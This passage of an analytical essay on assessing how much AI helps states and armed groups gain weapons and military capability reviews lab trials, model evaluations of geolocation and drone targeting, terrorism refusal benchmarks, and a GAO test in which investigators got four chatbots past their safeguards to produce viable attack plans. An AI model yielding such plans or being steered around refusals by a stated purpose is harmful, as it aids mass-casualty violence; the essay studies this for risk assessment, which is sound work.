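### Why the gain is larger on paper

In a written test, participants can submit the model's text as their answer. Participants with AI wrote longer answers with more explicit steps, and Zhang and colleagues infer that some answers contained text straight from the model. In the laboratory, participants still had to use the advice to produce living cells. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial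 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show a technique instead of describing it.

Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. A bad suggestion can waste days of laboratory work, so errors matter more there than on a multiple-choice test, where each one loses a single question.

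The size of a possible gain also depends on how well people do without AI. More than half of the internet group grew cells, so even a model that made everyone succeed could have raised that rate only 1.8-fold. Novices scored 5 per cent on the written questions, which left far more room for improvement. A high baseline cannot explain the result for the three core tasks together, where the internet group had plenty of room to improve and the AI group did no better.

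Results on one of the computer-based tasks suggest that the gain comes largely from finding the right knowledge. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave participants the scientific paper that the solution depended on. Participants with and without AI effectively tied, scoring 53 and 58 per cent respectively. The evidence is flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. The result still fits the general pattern, and it matters for the baseline because an actor who already has the key document may gain much less than one who would have to find it.

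The laboratory trial may also understate what practised users could achieve. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Those who used the models more did not succeed more often, which suggests that extra use alone would not have helped. But this comparison is hard to interpret, because people may use a model more when they are stuck.

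Neither 2026 study measured what AI adds for trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a bad answer and ask better questions, which would explain why other researchers have reported good results from pairing AI with trained staff. If so, a state weapons programme could gain more in the laboratory from the same model than an armed group with no biologist, although the armed group has more to learn. Assessors should not use the novice figures to estimate a state's gain.

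### What models do alone

Trials of this quality do not exist for most military work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (10 September 2026) instead tests how well models working alone can locate people and write software that steers small drones, two kinds of work that used to need scarce specialists.

Anthropic asked models to judge where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, without internet search or access to hidden location data. The models also had to estimate where 1,697 Twitter users lived from one week of their posts, this time with a search tool. The score in both tests was the median error, meaning that half the guesses were within this distance of the true location.

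| Model | Photographs, median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Posts, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Anthropic had no human scores for these photographs, so it used published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street scene is. Players in the top division had a median error of 151 km, and those in a middle division 1,714 km. The Mythos models comfortably beat the top division, and Kimi K3 fell between the two. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around and move within each scene, which should have helped them. They were also skilled amateurs working from a single scene,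 whereas a professional analyst would normally have search tools and other information about the person.

A median error of 37 km is usually small enough to identify a city or region, but it is too large to find a person. Mythos Preview placed almost a quarter of the photographs within a kilometre, but an intelligence officer would still need a way to tell those guesses from the rest. For 8 per cent of the Twitter users, at least one of six models reliably guessed a location within a kilometre of home, and most of those users had named a campus, a venue or a street. Anthropic attributes 17 per cent of these successes mostly to luck.

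Speed may be the clearer gain. In a third test, models had to link accounts that belonged to the same person in invented social media posts about protest movements. A human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical case of about 37,000 words, while Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best models on easy and medium cases but fell behind on hard ones, in which people had been more careful to keep their accounts apart. Because a model wrote the posts and their style was artificial, Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to estimate performance on real data.

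In the weapons tests, a model wrote flight software for a simulated small drone and revised it using the results of each test flight, up to a fixed number of flights. The figures below are success rates. A payload drop counts as a success if it lands within five metres of the target.

| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, conspicuous vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 5% | 15% |
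| Hit a vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Hit a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Drop a payload on a still target | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Drop a payload on a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | under half | 53% |
| The same in gusting wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

No model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. In a separate navigation test, no model reached its destination under the heaviest interference with satellite signals, and nearly all attempts failed under slow, subtle interference. Opus 5 arrived within five metres on about a third of flights when the signal dropped out. Kimi K3 flew competently with a good signal but ended more than 100 metres from its destination in every setting with interference. An opponent's camouflage or jamming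 would therefore remove much of what these models could offer on their own.

The gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3 ranged from 17 percentage points on a stationary payload target to 65 on a parked vehicle. Kimi K3 is no longer Moonshot's strongest model, so the gap may have narrowed since September.

Anthropic considers its drone results a floor, because the models had no internet, ready-made software or human partner, all of which a real engineer would have. The scoring also supports this reading, since it counts every attempt in a series of test flights, including the early failures, while an engineer would keep only the best version. However, the simulation may overstate the models' abilities, because its images are simpler than a real battlefield and nothing breaks or arrives late. Anthropic acknowledges that only tests on real hardware could show how the software would perform.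 It also draws policy conclusions from the results, including a case for restricting exports of advanced chips, and four of the five models in the drone tests are its own.

Anthropic states that it did not measure uplift directly. That would require comparing an engineer who uses a model with one who uses existing software. Ukrainian drones already use guidance systems of the kind in the test. A model that hits a parked vehicle 80 per cent of the time adds little for a group that can buy or copy such a system, but it could be a large gain for a group that cannot and has nobody who can write the software. Anthropic also expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint.

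### What models are willing to answer

A model that could help an attacker may refuse to. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, built a benchmark to measure how often this happens and described the results in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). It sent harmful requests to 27 models and, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*, graded 2,339 answers. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the questions covered 26 of the roughly 150 terrorist uses of AI that the organisation has catalogued.

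Models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they opened with a refusal or warning and then gave the content anyway. About a third of all answers gave help beyond what a web search would easily find. Roughly one answer in ten complied at least in part but added little or nothing to a search, so refusal rates alone overstate how much useful help the models gave.

The benchmark has a baseline. Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that his team at Tech Against Terrorism ran automated web searches for each request, collected what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded the difference. But this compares two texts, and no person tried to use either of them.

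The average across the 27 models also does not show what any particular user would encounter. Hadley's sample had 23 open-weight models, ranging from small to very large, and four closed ones. The National reported that full refusals reached almost 90 per cent for some models and fell below 50 per cent for one leading product. Two models whose safety training other people had removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. A determined actor will choose the most useful model it can get that also answers its requests, so the range matters more to an assessor than the average. That model may not be the one with the highest compliance rate, because removing safety training can make a model perform worse.

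Refusals also varied with the subject and the wording. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but about a third of those about some other weapons. For requests with identical technical content, compliance ranged from 17 to 42 per cent depending on the stated purpose. A benchmark with a different mix of subjects and purposes would have given the same models a different overall score.

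In October 2026 the organisation shared a larger round of tests with CBS News, covering more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (CBS News, 2026) reported that three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. That is a reasonable rule for a safety test, but the failure rate depends on how many questions testers ask. For example, a hypothetical model that gives such an answer to one question in 200 would fail a test of 100 such questions 39 per cent of the time and a test of 300 questions 78 per cent of the time.

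### The GAO test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, went beyond single questions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators used two of the platforms to plan a mass-casualty bombing and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four initially resisted, but the investigators got past their safeguards and had a plan from each in less than 12 hours.

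GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable, though they contained errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that one plan proposed a date when the expected event was not taking place. An Associated Press story published by WFTV, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), reported that site visits found roads in the wrong place on one map and, at another location, high walls that would have hidden the targets.

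The test shows that a determined and experienced person could get attack plans out of all four services, but not how much the services added. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the GAO report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added.

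FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no comparison without AI and therefore no measure of uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet its summary says that the platforms produced in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months, a claim that may well be true but that GAO did not test. GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support a ranking of the platforms, which had different scenarios.

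### From a graded answer to a person's success

An expert grading a model's answers can tell good ones from bad, which an attacker may be unable to do. In the laboratory trial, participants could ask unlimited questions of models that score well on expert-written biology tests, yet only 4 of 77 completed the core tasks. A benchmark that graded only the models' advice would have missed most of what stopped the others.

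Someone who gets a perfect answer can still fail because they lose their nerve, attract police attention or cannot obtain materials. GAO did not try to establish whether an actual attack would succeed. For safety, its investigators also left out or modified some checks, so they relied on experts' opinions instead of fully testing the instructions.

Graded answers to single questions might understate the danger. Hadley argues that people wrongly imagine a single decisive disclosure, when a would-be attacker who talks to a model for weeks may gain from many small corrections and from encouragement. This is plausible, but a test of single questions could not detect it. Such a test would also miss long conversations that make a novice confident in the wrong approach. Researchers would need a trial that follows people over time to find out which is more common, and no such trial exists for planning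 violence.

### How the measurements mislead

The main weaknesses push the result in different directions, so an assessor cannot correct for them all by adding a safety margin.

- A weak baseline makes the gain look larger. In Anthropic's test of Twitter posts, always guessing New York City gave a median error of 727 km, and every model looks impressive beside that. The laboratory trial set a better example by blocking AI for its comparison group and then asking whether anyone had used it anyway. Four of the 76 said that they had done so occasionally, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.
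- A short trial can miss a gain that would appear later. In the laboratory, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. With more time, that lead might have turned into more finished work, or both groups might have stalled at the same hard step. A state programme or a patient armed group has years, not eight weeks.
- Old models usually understate ability. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier. For willingness the error can run the other way. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions that GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI later put the ChatGPT requests to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which it said refused more often. Results for an old open-weight model stay relevant, however, because anyone who has a copy can go on using it.
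- Poor prompting hides what a model can do. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49 per cent and novices using models scored 25, so the novices lost about half of the available accuracy. A trial with untrained people measures their skill with AI as well as the AI, and that skill will probably rise as more people use the tools daily.
- Simulated settings can err either way. Anthropic's drones had one basic camera, which made the task harder than it would be with better equipment, but they flew in a world with simple graphics and no faulty parts. The laboratory trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and stocked the materials, which a real group would have to obtain for itself.

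## Working out what the actor needs besides the model

A trial can show that a model helps people with a task, but a real-world result also takes complementary inputs, meaning everything it requires besides the model. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a state needs to build a nuclear weapon, apart from the will: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and somewhere to build and test the device. A language model could do some of the specialists' work, but it cannot supply most of the rest.

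Scholars who study why actors acquire a technology and then fail to benefit from it disagree mainly about which input is usually missing.

### Money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, explains the spread of military innovations by how much money they require and how difficult the organisational changes are. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The money required depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian industry already makes it. The difficulty of the organisational changes depends on how far an armed force has to change its idea of its job, and on whose careers would suffer. An organisation's ability to make such changes is its organisational capital. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, summarises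 his evidence.

| Innovation | Financial cost | Organisational cost | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies. Most bought submarines and missiles to threaten carriers instead |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling over time | Low | The major powers, then some others. Many capable states relied on an American alliance |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High for established groups | Al-Qaeda, but not the Provisional IRA or the Basque group ETA |

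In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz described two possible futures. If useful military AI needed hardware that few countries could afford, it would spread slowly and the first adopters would keep their lead. If commercial companies drove its development, it would spread quickly, and the advantage would go to whoever designed the best forces, training and plans around it. He compared the second future to 1940, when both sides in France had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft but only Germany had worked out a new way of combining them. Now that open-weight models trail the best models on sale by about three months in general ability, the second future better describes the situation of anyone who uses models without building them. On Horowitz's theory, cost now excludes few users of AI, and organisational capital matters more.

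How much organisational capital an actor needs depends on how it uses AI. Horowitz points out that software for sorting drone footage, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, leaves ranks and jobs much as they were. Replacing piloted aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the fighter pilots who run many air forces. He cites the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier, as an example of resistance to this kind of change. AI that speeds up existing work is therefore likely to produce gains sooner than AI that requires reorganisation. Young armed groups with few settled habits may reorganise more easily than armies.

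The theory is hard to apply because nobody can observe organisational capital directly. Horowitz measured a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, while critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, argued that size is a better measure. The two measures give opposite predictions for a young group that has grown large. Horowitz also warns that arguments from an organisation's culture can become circular, since it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something before it tries. Past changes to an organisation's training or structure to use an earlier tool are better evidence.

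### How armies fight, and what their rulers fear

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) attributes military success mainly to force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons. Modern weapons inflict heavy losses on exposed troops, but troops who spread out, use cover, move in small groups under covering fire, and defend in depth can survive against better-equipped opponents. Better weapons therefore widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies.

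Biddle tested the idea on three battles, from 1918, 1944 and 1991, and on statistics from many wars. He also used a computer simulation of a Gulf War tank battle, in which American losses rose sharply once the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly and posted lookouts. If he is right, AI that finds targets faster will mostly hurt armies that hide badly, and an insurgent group using it would gain much more against a careless army than against a disciplined one. Small drones that watch a front line all day are a harder test of his argument than any of the battles he studied.

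Caitlin Talmadge explains in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) why some rulers do not let their armies become skilled. A ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty, limits large exercises, keeps decisions at the top and discourages officers from sharing information. These measures make a coup harder but also prevent the army from learning to fight as Biddle describes. Talmadge compared North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war in the 1980s. Iraqi units fought better after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of the controls late in the war, which suggests that his policies had held them back, rather than a fixed national weakness.

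AI might weaken this effect. Horowitz noted in 2018 that autocrats, who do not trust their people, have a reason to hand some military decisions to algorithms. A suspicious ruler might then get competent planning without competent, independent officers. But planning software needs accurate reports, and frightened subordinates often tell their superiors what they want to hear. Units that lose contact with headquarters also need someone willing to make decisions. Such a ruler may find AI more useful for monitoring his officers than for fighting.

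### Broad skills

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computers, improves work across a whole economy. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most from it, and that this is often not the country with the best inventors. Spreading it takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses. In his account, Britain benefited most from the first industrial revolution because it had many skilled mechanics. German chemists later led the world, but the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the United States training far more mechanical engineers.

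Ding's theory is encouraging for dependent states because they can train people to use models they could not build. Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Cipher Brief, puts AI adoption at 61 per cent in Singapore, 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 28 per cent in the United States, which ranks 24th. These figures show that wide use is possible without a frontier laboratory, but not that it has brought benefits, since they cover the civilian economy and adoption may mean little more than occasional use. The theory is less useful for armed groups because it concerns national growth over decades, and a group of 300 fighters may need only two or three people who use AI well.

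### Tacit knowledge

The novices in the laboratory trial were short of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and from other people. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) contrasts it with explicit knowledge, defined as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People can copy explicit knowledge and send it anywhere, but tacit knowledge usually spreads only when the people who have it move.

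The physicists who began the American atomic bomb project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos grew to several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become uninvented. A state that wanted them again would have to redo much of the work.

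In the 1960s, America's Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons background to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources, and they succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The experiment shows that capable people can reach a design from public documents, but it did not test the engineering because the physicists never had to build the bomb.

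For biological weapons, the fullest evidence comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet attempt to move production of an anthrax weapon from one institute to another. The second institute received 400 pages of documents and a sample but failed for two years. The original developers then came to help, and the work still took three more years. The resulting weapon differed from the original because the staff had to adapt the process to new equipment and surroundings.

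She also describes a Soviet centre whose leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. American scientists, who started without such teachers, told her they needed about two decades. Skill with one microbe did not carry over to the next, so a programme that switched microbes largely started again.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that management and working relationships could speed up or stall a programme, and that covert programmes suffered most because secrecy stops people from sharing what they know. A model might help a little, since a covert team can ask it questions that would be too risky to ask outside colleagues.

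Reviewers of the book that followed her article point out weaknesses in her evidence (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Jacques Hymans objects that she never defines success. She counts South Africa's programme as a failure, yet it made the assassination weapons it was asked for. He also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as she describes. Alexander Montgomery adds that a programme with so many problems is a poor test of whether a new technique would help a better-run one. Philip Egert thinks her framework leaves out terrorist groups' choices, since they can often get what they want from much simpler weapons. An assessor should therefore define the result the actor wants before asking how much skill it takes. An army that wants a weapon it can store, aim and control needs far more skill than a group that wants to frighten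 a city.

### Modelling the bottleneck: stages that must all succeed

The bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the result, however much the other inputs improve. How much AI can add despite a bottleneck depends on how the inputs combine. The figures in this and the next two examples are invented.

Suppose a group attempts a project with five stages, all of which must succeed. Three depend mainly on knowledge, and the group has a 0.4 chance of success at each. Two depend on materials, with chances of 0.2 and 0.3. AI then doubles the chance at each knowledge stage.

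Without AI: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.4 per cent

With AI: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3.1 per cent

The group's chance of success rises eightfold, to 3 per cent. Even a model that made success certain at all three knowledge stages would raise it only to 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. The eightfold rise is alarming if many groups are trying and a success would be disastrous, but any one group will still very probably fail.

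Doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the chance of overall success. The material stages matter more only because they have more room to improve. A chance of 0.2 can rise fivefold, while a chance of 0.8 can rise by only a quarter.

This calculation gives the group one try at each stage. A patient actor that can see when a stage has failed can repeat it.

| Tries allowed | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
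|---|---|---|---|
| One at each stage | 0.4% | 3.1% | 8 |
| Up to five at each stage | 44% | 56% | 1.3 |

The patient actor gains 12 percentage points and the hurried one fewer than three, although the hurried actor's relative gain is much larger. Repeated attempts take money, time and freedom from interference, which states have more often than hunted groups do. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent. In practice, a group that is good at one stage is probably good at others, so a few groups will do much better than the average suggests.

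The chain of stages suits undertakings that either come off or fail, such as a plot, a break-in or a first working weapon.

### Modelling the bottleneck: time

A state with money and patience will often succeed eventually, and the more useful question is how much sooner it will succeed with AI. If knowledge work takes up a share *k* of a project and AI makes that work *s* times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *k*) + *k*/*s*)

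Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a project can save at most the time that part takes. If knowledge work takes up 30 per cent of a ten-year project and AI removes it completely, the project takes seven years, so it goes 1.43 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7). If AI instead makes the knowledge work five times faster, the project takes 7.6 years.

The formula assumes that the parts are done one after another. Commey notes that when an actor works on several requirements at once, it has to wait for the slowest. If the state spends three years on design while building a factory for seven years, the project takes seven years even if AI speeds up the design. But the formula can understate the gain if better designs mean fewer failed tests, because AI then also shortens part of the other 70 per cent.

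The access lag also matters less the longer an actor takes to put a model to use. The Cipher Brief says that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months means little militarily. It cites no study for this, but if an army needs three years to put a model to good use, getting the model three months late lengthens the wait by only about 8 per cent. A single person who wants a chatbot's advice needs almost no time to start using it, so the access lag is nearly the whole delay.

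### Modelling the bottleneck: a strict minimum

Some work needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Suppose an air force can plan 60 flights a day, has crews for 25 and keeps 20 aircraft in working order. It flies 20 times a day. A model that doubles planning capacity to 120 adds no flights, even though a trial of the planners would show a large gain.

If the same model also helps mechanics find faults, so that 28 aircraft are ready each day, the air force flies 25 times a day because it has only enough crews for 25 flights. An assessor who looked only at planning would miss this, so it helps to ask what else the actor could use a model for, starting with its scarcest resource.

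A strict minimum fits steady output over weeks or months, such as flights, patrols or shells fired. It underestimates the result when more of one input can make up for less of another. If better plans let 20 flights achieve what used to take 30, the same number of flights achieves 50% more.

### Whether AI can supply the missing expertise

All these theories rest on technologies that could not teach anyone how to use them. Ouagrham-Gormley recalls in the Hear This Idea interview that Iraq and Libya obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium, which inspectors later found still packed in crates. Nobody in either country knew how to use them, and some parts were missing. A modern language model could have translated the manuals, explained the machines and answered questions at each step. If expertise is the scarce input, AI differs from the centrifuge because it provides some of it.

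Harvard's Belfer Center judges that language models can stand in for some of the tacit knowledge in biology that used to take decades of experience to acquire. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, which shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work from instructions. His case shows that tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than some claim, but he did this before chatbots existed, so it doesn't show how much AI lowers the barrier further. Chemicals also behave more predictably than living organisms, which is Ouagrham-Gormley's main reason for treating biology as a special case.

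*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues, by contrast, that such assessments overrate explicit knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge and the work of joining the stages together. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* adds that published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades, and that AI mainly makes them quicker to find.

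According to the best direct evidence, AI raised novices' scores on written questions far more than it raised their success in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The gap could narrow as models improve. In an interview around 2023, Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could have the skill to look at a dish of cells and judge whether they were healthy. Models now accept photographs, so researchers can test her view. The laboratory trial did not settle the question, because many participants never tried showing the model a photograph.

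The table separates inputs that current models can largely replace from those they cannot.

| Input | How far a model can replace it | What still limits the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Largely, for well-defined programs | Fitting the program to real equipment |
| Analysis of text and images | Largely | Someone has to check the results and act on them |
| Translation | Largely, for widely written languages | Slang, codes and small languages |
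| Instruction | Well for facts, much less for practical skill | Practice, and knowing when the model is wrong |
| Materials | Not at all, though it can advise on what to buy | Money, suppliers and the risk of discovery |
| Testing | Only where a good simulation exists | Sites, equipment and time |
| Trust | Not at all | Experience with the tool and with colleagues |
| Discipline | Hardly, though machines can take over some dangerous jobs | Training, leadership and morale |

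Testing is easy to overlook because a model's output can look finished. Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of researchers who asked a drug-design program to propose toxic molecules and received tens of thousands. They had made none of them and did not know which ones anyone could make. She points out that a promising drug candidate can still fail after years of work. Software for a small drone is much easier to test, since a simulator can run hundreds of flights overnight, but the last stage needs a real drone in real weather.

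Trust takes time because people have to learn when a tool is wrong. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz describes research with Lauren Kahn that found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it better. An armed group or a small army that has just adopted a model will probably have many people who know only a little about AI.

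Users who trust a tool too much will underestimate how often it is wrong. If a tool that identifies vehicles is right 80 per cent of the time and its users believe it is right 95 per cent of the time, they expect 5 mistakes in 100 and get 20. Horowitz adds that the problem grows as tools improve, because people stop checking something that is nearly always right. His remedy is training and procedure, which again require organisational capital. He also says that an assessor should ask who did the job before and how well. A tool that errs 20 per cent of the time is an improvement on an exhausted lookout who errs 40 per cent of the time.

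Machines can replace disciplined fighters in some jobs, since a drone does not run away under fire. Horowitz noted in 2018 that AI and robots appealed to rich countries with small populations because those countries could spend money instead of recruiting soldiers. This is harder for a poor group, which needs factories, spare parts and mechanics in place of brave fighters.

The limits in the table may not last. The Belfer Center warns that AI, biological data and modern manufacturing can together turn a digital design into a physical product, and an actor that can hire a company to make or test something no longer needs its own laboratory. An assessor should date any such list of limits and check it again when new services appear.

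For now, AI probably helps most where an actor has the materials, factories and a disciplined organisation but is short of programmers, analysts or translators. Many middle powers are in this position. Armed groups are more often short of materials and safe places to test, so they probably gain most from work done entirely on a computer, such as propaganda, fraud and sorting intelligence.

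## Comparing with past transfers of arms and technology to states

An estimate built from test results and a list of missing inputs can be badly wrong, so it should be checked against past transfers. Many states have bought, borrowed or copied technology they could not build, and in some cases historians know the results fairly well. An assessor who expects a state to gain more from AI than any state gained from an earlier transfer, or to gain it sooner, should be able to explain what makes AI different.

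For each case, this section covers what the state acquired, what else it had, what it could do afterwards, how long that took, and what remains in dispute.

### Libya against Chad, 1987

Between 1974 and mid-1975, Libya signed Soviet arms agreements worth nearly a billion dollars. The CIA's *Libyan-Soviet Relations* (1975) predicted that full delivery would give Libya far more equipment than it could absorb, and that Moscow would gain leverage through spare parts and training. By 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Comparing the Forces*, Libya had 535 combat aircraft and 2,800 Soviet tanks. The CIA's *Opportunities for Increased Soviet Support and Influence in Libya* estimated that 1,500 to 2,000 Soviet military advisers were there.

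Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, distrusted the army that had to use these weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *One Year Later* describes how he built up a 50,000-man Revolutionary Guard as a counterweight to the 71,000-man army, gave the Guard control of the ammunition depots and kept moving commanders so that none could gain a following. Soldiers missed their pay, and many deserted. Libya had occupied northern Chad in support of Chadian rebels, and it relied on them there as infantry and scouts. Late in 1986 many of the rebels changed sides.

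Chad's government had very little equipment, but it had foreign help. France sent 3,500 troops in 1983 and trained the Chadian army, and in 1985 the army's commander, Idriss Déby, attended a staff course in Paris. According to the Austrian Bundesheer's *45 Years of Wars and Insurgencies in Chad*, after returning he organised companies of about 150 men, each equipped with around a dozen Toyota pickup trucks carrying anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons. He based their tactics on desert raids. The trucks drove past the forward defences in scattered groups, gathered near the target and attacked at very close range.

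On 2 January 1987 this army overran the Libyan garrison at Fada. Chad reported killing 784 Libyans and losing 18 men. In March it captured Ouadi Doum, the main Libyan air base in the country. Time's *Chad Spoils of the Saharan Sands* reported an estimate that the base and the equipment Libya lost in the desert battles were worth nearly $1 billion. That is about as much as the 1974 and 1975 agreements were worth, without adjusting for inflation.

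Historians disagree about how much credit the Chadians deserve. French aircraft had bombed the runway and radars at Ouadi Doum in January. Time's *Disputes Raiders of the Armed Toyotas* put American military aid at $33 million over ten months, and the CIA's *Chad-Libya-France* (1987), written a week after Fada, judged that Chad could not keep fighting in the north without regular French and American supplies. *Kenneth Pollack's New History of Arab Armies* (2019), The National Interest's review of Pollack's study of why Arab armies fight badly, objects that Pollack glosses over this help, without which Libya might well have won. French officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A Bruise for Libya* credited better tactics and better equipment, including European anti-tank missiles.

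Chad also received a transfer, much smaller than Libya's and suited to the way its fighters already fought. It won at Fada about three and a half years after the French trainers arrived. By then, Libya had had its Soviet arms for more than a decade.

In August 1987 Libya retook the town of Aouzou using Chad's own methods, sending two battalions in four-wheel-drive vehicles with the support of more than 500 air sorties. An army that had used its tanks badly for years had copied a simple method within eight months of the battle of Fada. This did not win Libya the war, and Chad raided an air base inside Libya a week after losing Aouzou.

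The casualty figures may be too high. The CIA thought Chad's claim about Libyan casualties at Fada was probably exaggerated, but still judged that they ran into the hundreds. The military history website OnWar notes that the usual figure of 7,500 Libyan dead is extremely high for the forces involved.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq's purchases were at least as impressive. It had Soviet T-72 tanks and MiG-29 fighters and French Mirages. According to *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* (From Balloons to Drones), it also had 58 batteries of Soviet and Franco-German air-defence missiles, though these gave only thin cover. Its army had fought Iran for eight years. An American-led coalition of 795,000 troops nevertheless drove it out of Kuwait in under six weeks. Only 240 of the attackers died, a death rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war.

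*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argues that the coalition's losses in the 1991 Gulf War were so low because skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Most observers credited the coalition's technology, and some blamed Iraqi incompetence, but Biddle argues that neither alone explains the low losses. American tanks without the newest sights and armour did about as well as those that had them, and earlier armies had been as badly outclassed as Iraq's without losing so one-sidedly.

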